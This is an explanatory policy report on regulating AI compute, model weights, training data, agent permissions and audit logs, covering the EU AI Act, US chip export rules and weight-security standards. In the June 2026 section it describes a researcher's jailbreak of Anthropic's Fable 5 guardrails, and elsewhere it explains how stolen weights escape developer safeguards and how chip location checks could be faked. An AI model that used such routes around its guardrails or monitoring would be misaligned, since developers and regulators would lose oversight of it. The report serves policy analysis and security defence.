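# Regulating AI model weights, computing power, data, agent permissions and audit logs

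## The parts of an AI system and the laws that apply to them

Governments can regulate how people use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as to screen job applicants or score borrowers, or they can regulate the parts of the system itself. Laws or serious proposals now cover five of these parts: the computing power that trains and runs a model, the file that holds the trained model, the data it learned from, the permissions users give it, and the records of what it does.

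Different organisations usually hold these parts. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply one another with chips, data, models, money and staff. The map leaves out private deals, so the real network is probably denser. One firm can also have several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot.

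### One system from training to use

A hypothetical but typical developer wants to train a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It owns no suitable chips, so it rents several thousand from a cloud company for a few months. People in the field use "compute" for both this computing power and the chips that supply it. They usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it took.

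The developer also collects data, such as web pages, books, computer code and perhaps some conversations bought from a supplier. During training, the software predicts the next fragment of this text, measures the error and slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve its next prediction. When the rental ends, the cloud company gets its chips back, and the developer keeps the data and a file containing the weights. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model.

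Many developers keep the file on their own servers and sell remote access, so customers send questions and receive answers but never receive the weights. The developer in this example instead publishes the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. A company that sells remote access can close a customer's account, but this developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded, even if it deletes its web page.

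A software firm downloads the weights and builds an agent, which is software that uses a model to pursue a goal by calling tools and taking actions. The firm writes a program that gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model returns text that names a tool and the inputs for it. The program runs the tool, sends the result back to the model and repeats this until the task is finished. Only the program connects to outside systems such as a calendar or a bank, so the people who write and configure it decide which requests go through.

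A clinic in an EU country then subscribes. Its office manager connects the agent to the appointment calendar, the account the clinic uses to write to patients, and a bank account from which the agent may pay suppliers up to 200 euros without approval. These settings are the agent's permissions, which specify the accounts, tools, data and spending it may use and the actions that need a person's approval. When a patient asks to move an appointment, the agent finds a free slot, changes the booking and sends a confirmation. It also pays a laboratory invoice for 140 euros. The software firm's server records each step with a time stamp. These records form the audit log, which lets others check later what the system did.

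By that Tuesday, no single party holds the whole system. The cloud company has the chips, the developer has the training data, and the software firm has a copy of the weights, the agent program and the log. The clinic has the patient records and can withdraw the permissions, and the bank has its own record of the payment. If the 140 euros went to a fraudster, each party could blame another. Cen and colleagues list this fragmented responsibility among their reasons for mapping the supply chain.

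### How the five objects differ

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a standard source for the argument that computing power is unusually well suited to regulation. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. The owner of a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can measure processing power and verify reports of it, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips. According to the paper, access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder to restrict. The table extends the comparison to all five objects, using the clinic's system as the example.

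| Object | Can someone copy it? | Can someone count it? | Can outsiders see it? | Can the holder take it back? | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No; a factory has to make each chip | Yes, in chips or operations | Often, at large scale | Yes if rented; hard once sold | Cloud company |
| Weights | Yes, exactly and almost for free | The file's size, yes; the copies in circulation, no | No, once on a private machine | No, after publication | Developer, software firm and anyone else who downloaded them |
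| Data | Yes | Roughly, if the holder opens its files | Rarely | The holder can delete a dataset; the trained model stays as it was | Data suppliers and developer (training data); clinic (patient records) |
| Agent permissions | Yes, across many agents, though each use still runs through an account | Yes, as a list of accounts, tools and limits | Only by the services the agent connects to | Yes, within minutes; past actions stand | Clinic grants them; software firm, bank and other services enforce them |
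| Audit logs | Yes, and the holder can alter them | Entries, yes; missing entries, no | Only if the holder shares them | The holder can delete them, which is the danger | Software firm; the bank has a partial record |

A government can license chips because they are scarce objects that somebody has to manufacture and ship. Its best chance to regulate weights is before they are published. An agent's permissions can be changed for as long as it runs, so a rule about them can apply at any time. The holder of a log may prefer not to have it, so a regulator has to require people to create and keep logs. Compute is also less transparent than its row in the table suggests, because a large electricity bill is evidence that a data center is busy, but not of what the chips are calculating.

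Which part of an AI system a law regulates also determines who bears the burden. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sort the possible targets into seven groups, running from chip makers through cloud companies, data suppliers and model developers to the people who use the finished product. They say that, as a general rule, interventions further upstream are blunter. A limit on chips affects everything that anyone might later build with them, including the clinic's booking agent, while a limit on the agent's payments affects one clinic.

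### Older laws and where they fit badly

Three bodies of law that predate today's AI already reach some of these objects.

Under export controls, a government lists sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge, and an exporter needs a license, meaning official permission, to send a listed item to a given country, company or person. The United States applies these controls to advanced AI chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to put stricter chip controls into the year-end defense bill, which was not yet law in early December. Licensing works well for chips shipped to a known recipient, but much less well when a developer rents chips in another country or publishes model weights. Renting moves no chips across a border, so lawmakers who want to control it have to write separate rules for remote access. Published weights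 become available in every country at once, with no named recipient for a licensing officer to check.

Data protection law covers information about people. The EU's main law on this, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organisations to have a legal ground for collecting or using personal data, and lets people ask to see, correct or in some cases erase the data held on them. Curl and Rozenshtein identify three points at which AI creates privacy risks: when developers collect data to build a system, when users confide in it, and when somebody deploys it to gather and process new information. The law handles collection fairly well. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that had scraped billions of images from the web, reached a $50 million settlement over claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law and the privacy laws of other states. Existing rules also suit the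 clinic's patient list, but they are harder to apply to the weights. If an old forum post by one of the patients was in the training data, the weights file contains no entry under her name that anyone could look up or erase, only billions of numbers from which the model may or may not reproduce the post.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay when a defective product hurts someone or damages property. It is often strict, which means the victim need not prove that anyone was careless. The EU recently revised its product liability directive. A claimant needs a product, a defect and an injury, but the clinic's most likely mishaps, such as the agent sending one patient's test results to another, dropping a booking or paying the wrong account, usually cause no physical injury. It is also unclear which product failed, since the developer gave the model away, the software firm sold a subscription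 and the clinic chose the permissions.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives some measure of how far governments still rely on such inherited law. It codes the rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI, and the duties that exist mostly fall on those who apply AI rather than those who build the models. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The sample excludes the United States and China, so the figures describe countries that mainly receive models from elsewhere.

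### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the main binding law that distinguishes a model from the system built on it. A party's duties under the Act depend on its role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name, for payment or for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into their own products.

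In the example, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, and giving the weights away does not change that. The software firm is the provider of the agent, and the clinic is its deployer. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, interprets the Act the same way in *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* and adds that a deployer can become a provider. Under the definition above, that could happen if the clinic commissioned its own agent and ran it under its own name. Changes to the model can also move duties from one party to another. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises official answers on what happens when someone else modifies a model or fine-tunes it (trains it further).

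The Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the existing definitions of system and model cover agents, but describes this thinking as "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that, as a result, an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, with separate duties for the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer. The duties attached to the agent then depend on what it does, in which field, and to whom. The clinic's agent resembles the paper's customer-service type, which answers queries and processes refunds and so falls under transparency rules and the GDPR. If the clinic used it to rank job applicants, or to judge which patients are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would become a high-risk system subject to much heavier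 requirements.

Models have a separate tier. A general-purpose model counts as carrying systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations or if the Commission designates it, and its provider then has additional duties. The Commission may consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU moved several of the dates through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to technical standards and national supervisory structures that were running late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs as follows:

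- 2 February 2025: definitions and the bans on certain practices
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: transparency rules, and the start of enforcement, including against providers of general-purpose models
- 2 December 2026: a new ban covering AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material
- 2 December 2027: high-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring
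- 2 August 2028: high-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices

The duties for high-risk systems have therefore been adopted but do not yet apply. They will apply to most high-risk systems already on the market on the relevant date only if the design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

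### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, ties the new term to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and leaves older regulations and contracts unchanged. The term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but in federal documents issued since that date it can also refer to ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

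The order changes no statute and imposes nothing on private parties, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. It started a 60-day process to draft a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed the same day, is a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. Trump has since written that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, will make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, but neither the White House nor the regulator immediately gave details (The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms side by side on department websites in early December, and California's governor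 has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

### Five views on what to regulate

Some people would regulate computing power first, because chips are countable, hard to make and hard to hide in large numbers. Others care most about the weights, since a thief or hostile state that obtains the file has the model. A third group, drawing on privacy and copyright law, would regulate data, because much of what a model can do, and much of the harm it does to particular people, comes from its training data. People who worry most about agents would limit their permissions and require audit logs, so that errors do less damage and can be traced. Others would regulate only use, because the same chips and weights can serve a clinic or a fraudster.

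## The case for controlling computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues first made this case in full in 2024, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that governments can regulate AI through chips because chips are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or weights. A government that knows who holds large numbers of chips knows who could be training a powerful model and can question them. It can direct computing power to work it wants to encourage, such as academic research. It can also cut off a lawbreaking developer's computing power, whereas it can't take back an algorithm the developer has already learned.

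In practice the small number of suppliers probably matters most. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. A government that can restrict these companies' sales doesn't have to find every AI developer in the world. The United States can do so partly because its "foreign direct product rule" extends American export law to chips that factories abroad make with American technology.

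"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) is more cautious than some of the policy that followed it. It warns that badly designed controls could harm privacy and the economy and concentrate power, and it reports that some mechanisms were in pilot use while others still needed basic research. Controls on chips become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

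A government can control computing power when a company buys chips, when it rents time on them, or through features the manufacturer builds into them. US law now covers buying and renting.

### Buying chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. It measures a chip's speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip is processing. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both score 15,832.

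BIS used to presume that it would refuse licenses to export chips this fast to China. In January 2026 it moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). Combined shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The exporter must show that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. An outside laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the country, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. Faster chips still face a presumption of refusal, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

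Controls on sales to China would achieve little if a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could order the same chips. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they need a license whenever the chips are for a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group is the American list of more than twenty countries under an arms embargo, including China.

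Exporters needed to be told this because of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework that the Biden administration published in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, which left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. The guidance a year later explained that the parent-company requirement predated the framework and remained in force. It also assured genuine data center operators who otherwise complied with export law that they did not have to stop. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, had meanwhile added to the confusion, although that office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

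### Renting chips

Whether export controls covered rented computing power remained unsettled. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export law did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS reasoned that a cloud company ships nothing to its customer. It therefore seemed that a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in a neighbouring country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centers there supplied computing power to customers in China.

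The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Such a rule binds immediately while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The preamble cites national security because rented computing power on this scale could train and run models that help foreign militaries and intelligence services develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. This purpose is narrower than the one Sastry and Heim had in mind, since it concerns who gets the chips, not how safely anyone uses them.

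### The rule of 19 November, step by step

The new control, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, when the supplier has "knowledge" that their destination is a data center that supplies, or will supply, "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" of computing power "to or for" a restricted company. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to find out for certain.

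The control applies to data centers outside the United States, including those that American companies run. It does not apply inside the country, because installing a chip there is not an export. As the National Law Review article points out, the text therefore does not restrict a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data center.

Suppose a data center in Japan with 5,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Dubai company whose parent company is in Beijing. Those 600 chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 9.5 million, which is below the threshold.

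The operator might add 400 chips at a second site. BIS counts capacity across "linked data centers". These are facilities with physical or digital connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". If the two sites work that way, the customer has 1,000 chips and the rule applies.

**Intermediaries.** The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the data center's direct customer. Under the preamble, they cover a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) highlights the last case. A British software firm that rents 1,000 H100s in Japan and supplies its model to a bank in Shanghai could bring the data center within the rule, even if no Chinese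 company logs in.

**Customer checks.** To show it had no such knowledge, a chip seller must obtain information about how the data center screens its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. The screening must establish whether any person or company in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Katten advises operators to identify each customer's ultimate owners, ask how the customer will use the chips, prohibit resale to restricted companies by contract, and track the TPP each customer group receives across linked sites.

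Some data centers will not answer a seller's questions. The rule treats "declining or being unable to provide information sufficient to verify compliance" as a red flag and presumes that the seller has knowledge. The seller then needs a license unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this provision, sellers would be better off not asking.

A later change in how chips are used can require a license. Suppose in March the Dubai company asks the Japanese operator for 200 more chips, which would bring its total to 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP. The chips would stay where they are, but BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer within the country, so the operator would need a license first, even if it took no part in importing the chips. From 19 November, suppliers that ship without a license must also warn recipients about the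 requirement, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

A data center that was already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that applying by then is not enough.

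**Recommender systems.** The rule exempts computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed. The system must rank, filter or suggest existing items, so one that generates text or images does not qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The preamble, however, differs on existing arrangements, under which operators may continue for 90 days but then need a license. Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

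BIS will decide applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply. Case-by-case review is more lenient than its policy on sales. BIS presumes it will refuse a Chinese company's application to buy Nvidia's fastest chips, but it will consider on its merits an application to use them in Japan.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, products, quantities and TPP. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under export law, according to the preamble. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds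 that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a license unless only preapproved companies take part. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. This removed the country tiers, the special authorisation for trusted data centers, the exception for small orders and the control on model weights. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remains.

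### What the trigger allows

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives just under 758, so a restricted company can use 757 H100s at one data center, or one linked group, before anyone needs a license. For Nvidia's newer B200, the equivalent is 333 chips, according to the National Law Review article. The number of chips allowed falls as they get faster because the limit on total computing power is fixed.

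TPP can also be converted into training time. If the developer trains with 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 TPP divided by 16 is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At that speed, 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, take about 13.3 million seconds, or 154 days, and 10^26 operations take a little over four years.

Real training runs are slower, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The table therefore includes a case in which they run at an assumed 40 percent of their top speed. Using 8-bit numbers increases speed, because an H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16 and so does twice as many operations per second.

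| Assumptions for a system at the trigger | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, top speed throughout | 154 days | 4.2 years |
| 16-bit numbers, 40 percent of top speed | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 8-bit numbers, 40 percent of top speed | 193 days | 5.3 years |

A restricted company that stays under the trigger could therefore finish a run of 10^25 operations in roughly six months to a year. The rule would slow such a run but not prevent it. A run of 10^26 would take so long that the model would be obsolete by the time it finished, so the trigger is an effective limit at that size, provided that operation counts identify the models that matter.

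The company could rent 757 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would help it run many copies of a finished model, but it would help less with training, where the chips have to exchange results constantly. Connecting the sites for training might also make them "linked". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule on whether BIS adds up the use of different restricted customers. If it does not, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each use 757 H100s in the same building. If it does, a data center with many small Chinese customers could cross the threshold even if none of them is large.

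### Objections to the rule

The main legal objection is that BIS may lack the authority for some of this. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and for years it advised that computing services fell outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips through the cloud. Congress has not passed it, and if BIS needed the bill then, it is hard to see why it would not need it now.

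BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and the drafting partly supports that. The license attaches to the chip, which BIS already controls, and to what the exporter knows about its destination. This argument works well for a new shipment. It is weaker for a data center that bought its chips lawfully and later takes on a new customer, because BIS then has to treat a change of customer as a transfer of goods. It looks weakest for the 90-day deadline, which applies to services already under way, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the license would provide relief from.

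Lawyers have also objected to BIS's account of what its rules already required. Since 2023 a separate provision has required a license for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. In the preamble, BIS asserts that this always included shipments to a data center where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it invites violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "contestable". BIS's reading of "for" is possible, but exporters had the agency's published advice that cloud services were outside the rules, and as late as May 2026 its guidance told genuine operators that they need not stop. A company that relied on that advice now has to decide whether to report itself for something it had reason to think was legal.

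Businesses complain about cost and uncertainty. The trigger is less than half the 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a license. Operators have to learn about their customers' customers, though their contracts often give them no right to ask. They also have to plan for February without a definition of "significant volume", and waiting for clarification may leave them too little time to get a license.

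Katten answers the broadest version of this complaint by pointing out that the rule does not ban American chips. A data center in Europe can still buy them and serve ordinary customers. The rule mainly causes difficulty for large dedicated clusters, resellers who won't identify their clients, and affiliates of Chinese companies. BIS defends the ownership checks as a way to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that the strict checks are easier to defend than the vague deadline. BIS could clarify the deadline by publishing a definition.

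### Controls built into the chip

All the checks in section 744.24 depend on what data center operators find out about their customers and are willing to pass on. Some advocates of compute governance would prefer part of the evidence to come from the chips themselves.

A location check is simpler. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be on the Chinese mainland. Cheating is difficult because an owner can't make the signal travel faster. But a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since network congestion also causes delays,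 and a thief who extracts the key can sign replies from anywhere.

Under usage reporting, a more ambitious proposal, the chip or the software that controls it would record how much computing the chip did, for how long and with how many other chips, and would sign the record so that the owner could not alter it undetected. An inspector could see, without reading the customer's data, that several thousand chips had worked together for three months, which would suggest a training run.

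The November rule requires neither location checks nor usage reporting. Location checks are closer to use because they need little more than a protected key and a network of servers at known places. Usage reporting still needs a way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, even when the owner tries to disguise it, without exposing trade secrets.

A location check also would not have stopped the practice that led to the rule, which was renting chips remotely. A company in Shanghai can use an H100 in a Malaysian data center while the chip stays where its export license requires. Location checks help against smuggling, but to control rental, regulators would also need usage reports and the customer's name. They would have to get the name from the cloud company, because the chip does not record it.

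The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. That bill and the Remote Access Security Act will lapse unless they pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

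## The case for controlling model weights

Unlike chips, model weights are not bulky, scarce or hard to hide. A training run may occupy thousands of chips for months, but its main product is a file. The largest Chinese models have more than two trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. At one byte each, two trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours.

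Someone who copies a model's weights gets most of what the developer paid for. The weights and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) make up a complete, working model, so a thief can skip the data collection, the failed experiments and the rent on the chips. Copying the weights doesn't copy many of the safeguards. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, passes some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology from its public model Fable 5 to a different model. A thief running a stolen copy on his own machines could leave that step out, and Anthropic couldn't monitor his use, close his account or be sure of recovering every copy.

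Stolen weights don't include the training data or training code, which would help a rival build the next model. Even Chinese companies that publish their weights usually keep these back. A thief also needs chips to run the model for many users, and the model falls behind as developers release better ones. So theft matters most in the months after a model is finished, when its developer has the strongest reasons to guard it.

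Some people want to control model weights to prevent theft, which mostly means requiring developers to secure their own weights. Others want the government to decide who may lawfully receive or use a model, which gives officials a veto over the developer's customers, staff and publication plans. A company with perfect security might still need a license to send its weights to a subsidiary abroad, and the licensing requirement would not prevent theft.

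### Keeping weights from thieves

Most discussion of weight theft still uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The report describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

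| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
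| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and hire outsiders to try to steal them. They thought SL5 was not achievable in 2024, and that reaching it would probably take about five years and help from national security agencies.

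Developers have since put similar measures into their own safety policies. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its strongest model, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. The controls include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If a server can send out only 10 megabits per second, copying out a two-terabyte file takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in 2025, uses RAND's levels to recommend stronger protection for models with more dangerous abilities. These policies are voluntary, and the companies can change them.

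Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty is already in force, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show compliance, and its safety and security chapter fills in some of the detail. Signatories name the attackers they intend to withstand, who must include insiders and outside groups other than states. They keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights, encrypt the files, restrict access and have outsiders test the defenses.

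The Code's security commitment ends when a signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little. This exemption is sensible, but it means that whenever a stronger open-weight model is released, the commitment stops applying to some closed models.

California took a different approach in SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, including how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by publishing modest precautions and following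 them. Its duty to report stolen weights applies only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a company's best model without triggering that duty. The EU's "adequate" standard is vague, but it lets a regulator argue that a company's precautions are too weak.

### Classification 4E091

The United States came close to licensing the transfer of model weights in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the export control list. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2025), exporters would have needed a license for every destination, and BIS would have presumed refusal for most of them. An exception allowed transfers to companies based in a short list of low-risk countries. The rule also covered weights that a foreign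 company trained abroad on chips subject to American export law.

BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models built on published ones, if the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. A third exemption covered any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have become exempt the same day. The reasoning resembles that of the EU's Code, except that BIS measured a model's power by its training operations and the Code uses its capabilities.

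In January 2025, BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the congressional auditor, but BIS gave up enforcement that month. Some lawyers later described 4E091 as already rescinded, but according to Morrison Foerster, it stayed in the regulations until the rule of 19 November 2026 removed it.

Enforcing 4E091 would not have solved the problem that alarmed officials in the summer of 2026. That entry controlled model weights, and Anthropic was keeping the weights to itself while selling remote access to the model.

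### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic announced two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was a version of it with extra guardrails that made it suitable for public use, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). Within days, an Amazon researcher found a way around the guardrails, known as a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

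On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residency, including Anthropic employees.

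Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The government privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no precedent for one this broad.

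Lutnick cited two legal bases:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

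Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It added that recalling models on this standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to settle the dispute.

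The dispute ended in negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to approved organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained offline. OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners on the same day, at the government's request. On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic had pledged to address security risks in the models and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones.

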